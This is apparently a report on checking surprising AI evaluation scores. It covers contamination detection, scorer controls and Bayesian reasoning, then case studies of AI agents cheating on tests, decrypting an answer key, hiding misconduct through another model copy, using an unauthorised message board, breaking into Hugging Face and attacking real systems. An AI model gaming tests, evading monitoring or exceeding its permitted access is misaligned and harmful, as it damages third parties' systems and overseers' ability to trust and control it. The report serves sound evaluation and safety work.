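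Luck rarely explains a very large jump on a large test. If a model attempts each of 100 tasks once and the attempts are independent, the standard deviation of its score from run to run is at most five tasks. A rise from 15 to 45 tasks is six times that. Luck matters more on a test with ten tasks, or when a score is just above a threshold. AISI's open-source tool optstop helps here by continuing a test where the estimates are still uncertain and stopping where they are precise enough.

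Rerunning a test can't reveal a leaked answer through the score alone, for the same reason that retesting the Dutch swabs gave the same false result. Song's method, Cross-Context Verification, tries to detect leaks by comparing the answers themselves. Song reasons that a model that has memorized a fix will write much the same thing every time, while one that works it out will vary. Some variation remains even at temperature 0, the setting that makes a model's output least random.

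Song chose nine problems from SWE-bench Verified. On three, there were reports of models reproducing the official fix. Another three had faulty tests, and the last three had no sign of either problem. Claude Opus 4.6 attempted each problem in five separate sessions, for a total of 45, and saw only the description of the bug. Song then gave each problem a contamination score:

score = 0.5*g* + 0.3(1 − *d*) + 0.2(1 − *s*)

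Here *g* is the average similarity between the model's five fixes and the official one, *d* is how much the five fixes differ from each other, and *s* is the standard deviation of their similarity to the official fix. Five exact copies of the official fix would score 1. Song treated a score of 0.6 or more as a sign of contamination.

Three problems scored between 0.641 and 1, and the other six between 0.368 and 0.529. On the top two, the model wrote the same fix five times, in about five seconds and without any analysis. On the third, it wrote nearly the same fix each time, but that fix was quite unlike the official one, so Song concluded that the model had memorized a different solution. On one of the three problems that had been under suspicion, the model wrote five different fixes, each with an analysis. Song counts the earlier suspicion as a false positive, although it was based on an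 older model, Claude Opus 4.5, and may have been right for that model.

Song reports a complete separation between contaminated and uncontaminated problems, with *p* ≈ 0.012. This is the one-in-84 chance that three given problems out of nine would take the top three places at random. But Song decided which three problems were contaminated after seeing how the model behaved in these same sessions. The three problems suspected beforehand ranked first, second and fifth, which would give *p* ≈ 0.048.

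A more serious limitation is that the experiment contains no real successes. When Song also ran the model with the full code and the benchmark's tests, it solved the top two problems in all ten attempts and the other seven in none of 35. The experiment therefore tested whether the method can tell memorized successes from failures, but evaluators with a surprising score need to tell them from real successes. If a bug has one obvious fix, a skilled model might also write it five times in a row, and its answers would closely match the official fix. For now, identical answers are a good reason to examine a success more closely, but not to reject it. The method is at least inexpensive to run on short tasks, and needs only ordinary access to the model and a copy of the official solution.

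### Closing the leak and trying fresh tasks

Once the transcripts show how the model reached an answer, evaluators can block that route and rerun the affected tasks. They might remove a project's file history, delete a solution file or cut off internet access. The new results show how much of the score depended on the leak. This is more informative than marking every success that used the leak as a failure, because a model that copied an answer may also have been able to work it out.

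Blocking a leak can also remove legitimate help. CAISI found that models mostly used the internet to install software, and that in hacking tests they also consulted ordinary documentation. It now runs coding tests fully offline but lets models install packages and visit approved sites during hacking tests. If evaluators cut off everything and the score falls, they won't know whether it fell because the model lost access to the answers or to the tools. Running the previous model under the new conditions helps, since it loses the same tools.

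Closing one leak doesn't fix leaks nobody has noticed, or remove anything the model memorized in training. To check for those, evaluators need new tasks that have never been online. The new tasks should be as hard as the old ones, which is difficult to arrange. Evaluators can compare how long skilled people take on each set. They can also test the predecessor model on both. If it solves about the same share of each set after the same audit, the sets are probably about equally hard for models of that kind.

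Writing and testing good tasks can take weeks, so it helps to keep some in reserve. A small reserve gives only a rough estimate. If a model solves 16 of 50 fresh tasks, its true success rate on tasks of that kind could plausibly be from about 20% to 46%. That would be enough to distinguish it from a model that solves hardly any, but not to tell whether its true rate is above or below a threshold near its measured score.

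### Running controls

Controls are runs where evaluators already know what should happen. One kind uses a much weaker model that ought to fail. If it passes many of the tasks, they may be easier than expected, or the scorer may be accepting bad answers. Irregular normally includes a baseline model in its tests. But a weak model may fail because it isn't skilled enough to find or use a leak, so its failure doesn't rule one out.

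The other kind of control is a task with no legitimate solution, such as finding a file that evaluators have deleted. Any pass on such a task must be false, so these tasks directly test for scorer faults and some kinds of cheating. However, a clean result on only a few tasks is weak evidence. If a scorer passes none of 20 impossible tasks, its false pass rate could still be as high as 14%, since 0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05.

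Evaluators should run impossible tasks in a secure environment, because a persistent model may look for a way out. AISI accidentally made a hacking test impossible by misconfiguring it. The model tried to reach AISI's evaluation systems by writing code and running it on an outside internet service, which set off a security alert. AISI reports no damage or leak, but thinks the attempt could have succeeded against less secure systems.

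### Measuring the ability another way

Even a test with no leaks and a perfect scorer may measure something narrower than its name suggests. A model that does well on short hacking puzzles may fail in a large company network. Evaluators can check this with a second test that requires the same ability in a different form, as AISI did with its cyber ranges. The two tests should not draw on the same public exercises, or both could be contaminated.

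Cheating made METR's time horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol unreliable, and discarding the cheating attempts left no data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR therefore turned to other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and to the long-term trend in AI abilities. This was sensible, but a model that cheats on one test may also cheat on others, and a trend is weak evidence about whether a new model has departed from it.

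Researchers can also study how a model works internally. Grey and Segerie (2025) argue in *Safety by Measurement* that this gives a different kind of evidence from testing the model's behaviour, and that the two are stronger together. Studying a model's internals requires access to its weights, the numbers that training produces, and companies with closed models rarely give outsiders that access.

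If two methods disagree, both may be right. The model may be good at the part of the skill that one test measures and poor at the part that the other measures. In that case, evaluators should describe the narrower ability they found instead of using the name of the broader skill.

### Replication by outsiders

Outsiders can find mistakes that a team has stopped noticing, and have less reason to prefer a particular answer. They should bring their own harness or tasks where they can, so they don't repeat the team's mistakes. They need access to at least the exact model version. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR also received the model's unedited reasoning, a setup guide for the harness and a "railfree" version, presumably one with fewer safeguards.

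Such access often comes with conditions. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions or tone. But it points out that OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions based on private information, and warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

Sharing transcripts takes less work than a full replication and can expose many of the same mistakes. The SWE-bench project publishes logs of the runs on its leaderboard. When people discovered that models could read later versions of the code in a project's file history, they used the logs to assess how this had affected the results. CAISI suggests that evaluators who want to keep some tasks secret could share transcripts for a representative subset.

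Replication is the slowest check, and there may not be time for it before a release. AISI warns that if developers release models faster, outside evaluators may come under pressure to skip the verification that a reliable result needs.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that solves at least 30 of 100 hacking tasks. The last model solved 15. Evaluators expected the new one to solve about 20, but it solved 45, with one attempt at each task.

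On the first day, they save the logs and the test environment, turn off internet access for further runs, and write a short note of the result. They then read the 45 successful transcripts and find that in 12 of them the model downloaded a published solution. They also regrade all 100 answers by hand. This confirms all 55 failures but shows that five of the remaining successes are wrong answers that passed because of a fault in the scorer, which leaves 28 successes.

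The model has not yet had a fair attempt at the 12 tasks with downloaded solutions. If the evaluators stopped here, they would count those tasks as failures and report that the model was below the threshold. Instead, they block the published solutions and run the 12 tasks again. The model solves four, which brings the total to 32.

The same audit also covers the predecessor model. One of its 15 successes used a published solution, which it can't reproduce once the leak is closed, and another was counted as a success only because of a scorer fault.

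| Stage | New model | Predecessor |
|---|---|---|
| Original score | 45 | 15 |
| Without successes that used a published solution | 33 | 14 |
| After regrading | 28 | 13 |
| After closing the leak and rerunning | 32 | 13 |

The jump has shrunk from 30 tasks to 19. If the tasks are a fair sample of hacking problems, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in success rates is roughly 8 to 30 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. On 50 fresh tasks, the new model solves 16 (32%) and its predecessor 6 (12%), so memorized answers are unlikely to explain it either. A much weaker model solves only one of the original tasks, and the repaired scorer passes none of 20 impossible ones. The new model also gets further than its predecessor in a simulated company network. The improvement is real but smaller than first measured.

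The score is still above the threshold, but only by two tasks, and another run could easily produce 29. Repeating the test several times would give a more precise average. Before seeing that average, the developer should decide how to treat a result so close to the threshold.

### What a warning needs and what a public claim needs

An internal warning needs only the first two checks and a quick look at a few of the successes. In the example, the evaluators could send one on the first day: "The model solved 45 of 100 tasks. We expected about 20. We have saved the logs and turned off internet access, and we haven't yet checked for leaks or scorer faults." Their managers can then avoid giving more users access to the model while the checks continue. If reading even a few transcripts would take days, the evaluators should send the warning first.

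A public claim that the model has crossed the threshold needs much more checking, because outsiders can't easily correct it and other developers may act on it. Ideally, evaluators would complete all nine checks. If a full replication would take too long, they can let an outside group read the transcripts and regrade the answers, and say publicly that nobody has yet repeated the test. They should also publish the test settings, the number of transcripts people read, the way they counted cheating and the uncertainty in the score.

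A developer can use the grades from outbreak investigations for the stages in between. The finding might be suspected after the first two checks, probable once it has passed checks 3 to 7, and confirmed when a different method and an outside group support it. In the example, the developer would have good reason to start preparing its extra safeguards when the finding became probable, several weeks before it was confirmed.

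A public claim that the score was a false alarm needs equally careful checking. Before the evaluators in the example reran the 12 tasks, they had found 17 bad successes and a total below the threshold. If they had announced a false alarm then, they would have been wrong.

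## How far a surprising score should move belief

### Where the expected score comes from

Most forecasts of a new model's score come from a trend line through earlier models. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and tracks how fast the best score rises. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Non-reasoning models have improved by only 6 points a year.

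Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 on the index in June 2024. On the slower line, which rises 6 points a year, the best model that December should have scored about 133. OpenAI's o1 scored about 143, more than a year and a half ahead of that line. The gain was real and came from a change in how OpenAI trained its models.

Evaluators also have to decide which models to include. Epoch AI and METR have usually used only models that set a new record, but a record can depend on a tiny difference. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 Pro's record by 162.5 to 161.7, although the 90% interval around each score was about six points wide. Epoch AI therefore prepares the data in four ways when it checks whether progress has sped up. One uses the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set records.

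Another approach is to predict scores from a model's size, since scores tend to improve regularly as models get larger. Kearns warns that these predictions ignore measurement error, so they can fit the quirks of particular benchmarks.

### METR's test of a faster trend at Anthropic

In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. METR then spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. METR estimated that Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

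The true uncertainty is larger than the interval indicates. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models. When METR varied its assumption about the spread of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

The old rate is also uncertain. Anthropic's progress was fairly slow for a time before late 2025, which may make the later rise look steeper than it is. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

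A single jump can look like a faster trend until later models are available. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a one-time jump at Claude Mythos, with growth at the same rate before and after. The newer internal models don't fit that pattern, and including them raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. AISI had no later models to compare when it tried to interpret the jump in its cybersecurity results.

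Even if the trend has changed, the cause is uncertain. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts by a pseudonymous writer, suggests another explanation. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Anthropic may have got the same boost from reasoning training a year later. In that case the acceleration would be real but poor evidence that AI is speeding up AI research.

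One of Anthropic's capability thresholds depends on this comparison. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* by Cotra (2026), Anthropic will treat the threshold as met when progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much and AI is plausibly the reason. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. An estimate of 1.4 would put the company well below the threshold and 2.9 well above, so the choice of baseline could determine whether the threshold is met. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from July had crossed an early warning threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

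Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The benchmark estimate also covers only tasks with clear answers. When METR later asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A trend in coding scores is therefore a poor predictor of performance on tasks that need judgment.

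### How much of a score is luck

Even with a perfect forecast, scores would vary by chance. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 tasks, and those tasks are a random sample of all the similar tasks that evaluators could have written. The standard error, a measure of how far a sample's score typically falls from the true rate, is

√(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.049,

or 4.9 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends about twice that far in each direction, from roughly 30% to 50%. Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains how to apply this and related methods to AI tests.

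Giving the model more attempts at each task reduces only part of the error. If half of the variance comes from luck on individual attempts, ten attempts per task lower the standard error from 4.9 points to 3.6. Unlimited attempts would lower it only to 3.5, because the remaining error comes from which tasks are in the test and can be reduced only by adding more tasks.

Related tasks make the standard error larger. Suppose the 100 tasks come in 20 groups of five, and the tasks within each group use the same piece of software. A model that understands the software may solve all five, so the test provides less information than 100 unrelated tasks would. If the correlation between results within a group is 0.5, the variance is 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3 times as large, and the standard error rises to about 8.5 points. Miller found that accounting for such groups more than tripled the standard error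 on some popular tests.

Comparing two models task by task on the same tasks reduces the error in the measured gain. Say the predecessor solved 30 of the 100 tasks and the new model solved 40. If evaluators treat the two scores as separate samples, the standard error of the difference is 6.7 points, so a ten-point gain could easily be luck. If they instead match the results by task and find that both models solved 26, only the new model solved 14, and only the predecessor solved 4, the standard error is 4.1 points and the 95% interval for the gain is about 2 to 18 points. If the models were equally good, the 18 tasks that only one of them solved would split at least this unevenly only about 3% of the time.

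Evaluators such as Epoch AI and METR now publish intervals with their estimates, but readers need to check which errors an interval covers, because standard errors don't account for leaked answers.

### Two hundred chances of a surprise

A developer that runs 40 evaluations on each of five checkpoints compares 200 scores with their forecasts. If it flags every score high enough that luck would produce it only 5% of the time, it will flag ten on average even when every forecast is right. A manager who sees only those ten results may think something remarkable has happened.

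The developer could make the 5% rule stricter with the Bonferroni correction, a common method that divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. If the standard error is 4.9 points, this raises the cutoff from about 8 points above the forecast to about 17. The stricter rule removes nearly all the false flags but also misses some real gains. It would flag a true gain of 12 points only about 15% of the time, compared with about 79% for the 5% rule.

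Keeping the looser rule and retesting the flagged abilities on new tasks is usually better. On average, only one in 20 flags caused by luck will survive the retest, while a true gain of 12 points will pass both rounds about 62% of the time. Real gains will also tend to look smaller in the second round, because evaluators selected them for their high scores. A fall from 45% to 40% is therefore no reason to dismiss the original result.

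Checkpoints from one training run are similar, so false flags tend to come in groups. The average is still ten a month, but there may be none one month and thirty the next. If all five checkpoints do surprisingly well on the same test, the five scores may all reflect a single coincidence, such as the test happening to contain tasks that suit this family of models.

### From a flag to a probability

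Suppose 5% of the models that evaluators test have a dangerous ability. The test flags 90% of the models that have it and 10% of those that don't. Of 1,000 models, 50 have the ability and the test flags 45 of them. It also flags 95 of the other 950, so 45 of the 140 flags are correct, or about 32%. This share is the test's positive predictive value, and it falls as the ability becomes rarer. The New Hampshire hospital had the same problem with its pertussis PCR results.

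Bayes' rule gives the same answer in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how much more often the evidence turns up when the ability is real than when it isn't. Here it is 90% ÷ 10% = 9. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 19 by 9 gives odds of 9 to 19, or a probability of about 32%.

Now the evaluators try an independent method that detects 80% of real cases and wrongly flags 5% of the others. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 16 and raises the probability to about 88%. A negative result has a ratio of 20% ÷ 95%, or about 0.21, and lowers it to about 9%. That is still almost twice the original 5%, so a negative result doesn't fully cancel the flag.

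The size of a surprising score mainly helps rule out luck. Leaked answers can push a score far above what was expected as easily as a real ability can.

Evidence with a likelihood ratio close to 1 should hardly change anyone's mind. METR (2026) found such evidence in Anthropic's February risk report, which used a staff survey to support its argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The survey was small, its wording and answer options were poor, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR thought the survey was weak evidence about the overall risk. METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because it had other evidence, including its own evaluations of the model.

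### Repeats that share a fault

Most repeats of a test are not independent, so they usually raise confidence less than independent repeats would. Three independent positive results, each with a likelihood ratio of 9, would raise the probability that the capability is real from 5% to 97%.

Suppose 76 of the 95 false flags come from leaked answers and the other 19 from luck. A second run on the same tasks will remove nearly all of the 19. The 76 models with leaked answers will pass again, and we assume the 45 with the real ability will too. That leaves 45 real cases out of about 121, or 37%. Further runs on the same tasks would change almost nothing.

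| Positive runs of the same test | Probability if runs were independent | Probability if most false flags come from a leak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 32% |
| 2 | 81% | 37% |
| 3 | 97% | 37% |

Repeating the test was still worthwhile, because it almost ruled out luck. The evaluators now need a test that the leak can't affect. If they use the independent method on the 121 remaining models, a positive result raises the probability from 37% to about 90%.

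Kearns similarly argues for using many benchmarks, since errors in individual tests should partly average out. Averaging works for errors that differ from test to test, but not if a developer has tuned its model to all of the benchmarks.

People can also mistake a loose fit between two pieces of evidence for independent confirmation. In informal polls, which METR treated as very loose evidence, Anthropic staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. Cotra estimates that AI would have to speed up researchers' work perhaps tenfold to double overall progress, partly because experiments also need computing power and new ideas get harder to find. The two figures are surprisingly close, but Cotra says the required speedup could be substantially higher or lower than tenfold. A poll result of 6 or 20 times might have seemed to fit too, so the match adds only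 a little support.

### When nobody knows the base rate

All these calculations depend on the 5%, but nobody knows the true figure. Health departments have years of records for common diseases, but there are no such records for a new AI ability. Even well-informed people start from very different expectations. Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, whereas Anthropic had estimated at least 1.5 times in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR's report.

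Developers could keep a record of past flags and whether each one proved real. If 3 of 20 earlier flags had been real, the 95% interval for the true share would be about 3% to 38%. This range is wide, and the next ability may be unlike the previous ones, but it is more useful than a guess.

Evaluators can also repeat the calculation with several starting probabilities and see whether the decision changes. The table uses the same error rates as before and again assumes a leak that affects repeats of the original test. Its last three columns show different ways of following up one flag.

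| Probability before testing | After one flag | Same test again, positive | Independent method, positive | Independent method, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 10% | 59% | 2% |
| 5% | 32% | 37% | 88% | 9% |
| 20% | 69% | 74% | 97% | 32% |
| 50% | 90% | 92% | 99% | 65% |

How sure a developer must be before acting depends on the consequences of acting and of waiting. Suppose it would delay a release if it thought the model more likely than not had the ability. Someone who initially put the chance at 1% or 5% would not delay after one flag, but would after a positive result from the independent method. Someone who started at 20% would delay after the flag, but would reverse that decision if the independent method gave a negative result. All of them should want the independent result because it could change their decision, while another positive run of the same test would not. Someone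 who started at 50% would delay the release whatever the independent method showed, so they have no reason to wait for it.

The error rates are uncertain too. An independent method that raises no false alarms on 20 models without the ability could still have a false alarm rate of 14%, as could the scorer that passed none of 20 impossible tasks. At that rate, a positive result would raise the probability from 32% to 73%, not 88%, which would still justify a delay under the same rule. But for someone who started at 1%, a positive result would give only about 34%, and the release would go ahead.

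## Why finding an artifact does not always close the case

An evaluator who traces a surprising score to leaked answers has shown that the score is a poor measure of the ability under test. Usually nothing needs to be escalated, as when a model has memorised some bug fixes. But showing that the model didn't do the task in the intended way only invalidates the score. To decide whether there is anything to escalate, evaluators have to look at what the model did instead, how much skill it took, and whether it would matter if the model did the same thing outside a test.

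### Eleven answers on BrowseComp

In March 2026, Anthropic corrected Claude Opus 4.6's scores on BrowseComp, the web-research test whose answer key the model had decrypted. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a better cheating detector had flagged the model's answers to 11 of the 1,266 problems in the runs where the model worked as a team of agents. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those 11 problems, and the model still solved eight. Its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%, or from 1,099 correct answers to 1,096.

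For the single-agent score, Anthropic instead marked the three flagged answers as wrong without rerunning them, and that score also fell by 0.24 points. If it had done the same with the 11, the team's score would have dropped to 85.94%. Rerunning is fairer, but a block list covers only the copies of the answers that somebody has found, and Anthropic's earlier list had missed some. The correction is small either way, and anyone interested only in the score could have stopped there.

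In two cases, however, the model worked out which test it was taking, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption*. It first made hundreds of searches for the answer, in one case using about 30 million tokens in a dozen languages. It then began to suspect that such an oddly specific question came from an exam, and went through a list of known AI tests. It ruled one out after checking 122 of its questions and settled on BrowseComp. It found the public code for decrypting the answers, wrote its own version, and looked for another copy of the data when its tools couldn't read the first. In one case it checked the decrypted answer with an ordinary web search before submitting it, and in the other it submitted the answer without that check.

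The model tried the same approach on 16 other problems and failed. In four of them, it was so occupied with looking for the test that it never gave a usable answer. None of these 16 attempts could have raised the score. Reviewers who looked only for correct answers to strike out would therefore have counted two cases, while reviewers who looked at the model's behaviour would have counted 18, or about one problem in 70.

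*Anthropic Says AI Cracked Encryption! The Key Was in the Lock*, an angry post on the security blog flyingpenguin, argues that this was not very impressive. OpenAI, which made BrowseComp, had scrambled the answers mainly to keep them out of search engines. The password was in the same public file as the scrambled text, and the published code to combine them was about five lines long. The post also points out that real access controls worked. Login requirements stopped six attempts, and file types that the model's tools couldn't handle stopped three more.

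The blog is right about the encryption. Escalating the case as "a model can now break ciphers" would have been a false alarm. But the criticism doesn't address most of the behaviour. Nobody had told the model which test it was taking. It identified the test from the style of a question, then kept going through several obstacles. Even the blog calls it interesting that the model found a usable copy elsewhere. Anthropic did not consider the behaviour an alignment failure, because nobody had restricted the model's searches, but it did see a warning about how far a model might go to finish a long task. That seems about right, and it calls for a modest escalation. People who run tests on the open web needed to hear about it promptly, but there was no reason to restrict the model.

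### METR's two conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol

METR couldn't reliably measure GPT-5.6 Sol's ability, but the same evaluation let it reach a more definite conclusion about the model's conduct. Its ability estimate ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it counted cheating. METR had seen the model use intermediate submissions on one task to learn about the hidden tests, and extract hidden source code on another that gave away the expected answer. OpenAI had also told METR about incidents inside the company, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misconduct. METR concluded that the model had overt undesirable tendencies, including cheating and hiding misbehaviour.

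Discarding the cheating runs is a reasonable way to clean up a measurement, but those runs also contain most of the evidence about the model's conduct. A team that deletes them, or marks them "invalid" and never looks at them again, loses evidence that is still valid.

METR found the visible misbehaviour reassuring, because a company that detects and reports cheating would probably also detect something worse, such as a model systematically seeking power. METR said it might become more concerned if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. The low cheating rates that Cawley described in December could mean either that the newest models have become more honest or that they have become better at cheating unnoticed.

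A weakness in the argument is that people can detect misbehaviour without understanding it. In its evaluation, published on June 26, METR cited OpenAI's monitoring of its internal models as one reason for reassurance. The next day, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged suspicious activity by AI agents. The on-call staff investigated and decided they did not need to stop the evaluation.

### What people noticed before the Hugging Face intrusion

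That alert was one of several signs before the July break-in at Hugging Face. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | How people understood it |
|---|---|---|
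| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the board |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents using the board | On-call staff decided the evaluation could continue |
| July 4–5 | Heavy agent activity caused an outage, and OpenAI opened a security incident | Staff fixed the weaknesses they had found and resumed cybersecurity evaluations |
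| July 8–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face, with the worst of it from July 11 | OpenAI did not yet know |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, which it had detected itself | It knew that an AI agent was responsible but not which model |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face | It asked, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected its own data |
| July 19 | A second OpenAI alert flagged unusual activity involving credentials | OpenAI began stopping evaluation runs and investigating |
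| July 20 | OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion | It now knew that its own models were responsible |
| July 21 | OpenAI disclosed its involvement | It called the incident unprecedented |

About eight weeks passed between the first observation and the disclosure, and OpenAI took 23 days after the June alert to make the connection. The victim, Hugging Face, noticed first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that its AI-assisted monitoring had detected the intrusion earlier that week. In its July 21 statement, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the activity internally, and credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping it on Hugging Face's systems. Both statements can be true, but Hugging Face went public three days before the alert that set off OpenAI's investigation.

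In July, OpenAI staff responded to two early signs, an outage and exposed credentials. These were real faults and staff fixed them, but they had no shared record connecting the faults to the agents' behaviour. One team had seen the message board in May and another had traced an alert to it in June, yet the leaders of the July response didn't know the board existed. OpenAI says that the broader implications of the board "were not yet understood" at the time. If the June responders had filed a one-line note saying that agents were using an unauthorised channel to help each other, and the July team had read it, they would have had a reason to ask whether the agents would do it again.

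It is easy to judge the people on call too harshly. OpenAI says only that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Judging the June decision fairly would require knowing how many similar alerts they had received that month and correctly set aside.

The evaluation scores would have been little help. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities on its own. OpenAI found that most of the agents involved had already obtained the right answers by cheating, in many cases days before. They carried on because they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had found the answers. Their later work did not raise their scores. An evaluator who voided the cheated answers would have had a more accurate score but would still not have known that the agents were inside another company's servers.

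The choice of tasks was a useful clue, though. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had answered correctly before the incident. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% came from those 198. Teams that know which of their tasks have never been solved can review any run that suddenly passes one or puts an extraordinary amount of effort into one.

An artifact can also do harm later if it occurs in training, because the model learns from it. During a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the intrusion, agents increasingly probed the systems around them, and some earned rewards for answers they got this way. In one case, an agent copied the program it was supposed to recreate and earned full credit. OpenAI thinks such rewards may have made the later behaviour more likely. Correcting the score may be enough when a scorer is faulty in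 an evaluation, but when the fault occurs in training, somebody also has to find out what the model learned from it.

### How Anthropic revised its diagnosis

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, describes a review of 141,006 runs. In three incidents, Claude models had reached the internet during hacking exercises and gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. According to their prompts, the models were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, which had built the exercises, knew about the misconfiguration at the time. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact hadn't noticed the intrusions.

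The test setup had an obvious fault, so it was natural to put most of the blame there. Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The models had believed, "arguably reasonably" in Anthropic's view, that the real systems they found were part of the exercise. The main evidence for this belief was that it appeared in their reasoning.

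Some details already did not fit the explanation well. One model, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package in a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. Early in the run, it had reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be a real attack and unacceptable. It then persuaded itself that the internet was fake, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that its target was real, and continued anyway. Anthropic criticised how far Mythos 5 had gone but accepted the model's stated belief without questioning it.

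Five days later, on August 4, AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during AISI's own testing, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, so an accidental connection could not explain this case.

Anthropic then published a full alignment assessment with a different diagnosis: the models showed biased reasoning, interpreting evidence selectively to justify what they were doing, and recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also acknowledged that in July it had relied too heavily on the models' own statements when judging what they believed.

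The new diagnosis rests largely on resampling experiments, in which researchers restart a model from a chosen point in the saved transcript, change the evidence it sees, and check whether it acts differently. If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it sincerely thought the internet was simulated, clearer signs of a real internet should have made it stop. Those signs made it more willing to acknowledge that it might do real harm but hardly changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

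An edited transcript still contains the model's earlier claims that it is in a simulation, and the model may just be sticking to them. In a second test that helps with this problem, Anthropic showed individual outputs from the run to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the earlier context. The fresh copies were much more likely to take the outputs as signs of a real system. So the model could read the evidence correctly, but something about being in the middle of the task led it to a more convenient answer. Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity, but describes that evidence as weak.

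The same method gave a different result for Opus 4.7. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. It seems to have assumed it had permission and almost never checked. The two models therefore need different remedies even though they did similar damage, and nobody could have learned this from the misconfiguration or the harm.

The third model, an internal research model, had seemed encouraging in July. It stopped as soon as it identified its target as real, and Anthropic cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond better. But when researchers restarted it from points in the same run, it kept attacking in most of the new attempts, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

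Anthropic still believes that none of this would have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated, and it does not see a new kind of misalignment. It found no attempt to hide evidence, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. The misconfiguration explains how the models could reach real systems, and the biased reasoning and recklessness help explain why they attacked those systems. Anthropic would have missed these behaviours if it had closed the case after fixing the connection. It has since added tests for them to its pre-release checks, including a misconfigured exercise with no legitimate solution.

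Anthropic also had to correct the number of incidents. For the July review, it had used an AI agent to find the runs in which Claude might have had internet access, and the agent missed some. Staff found the missing transcripts in August while gathering material for an independent investigation by METR. These included a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The first report covered only the 141,006 runs that the search had found, so finding no further incidents among them could not rule out incidents in other runs.

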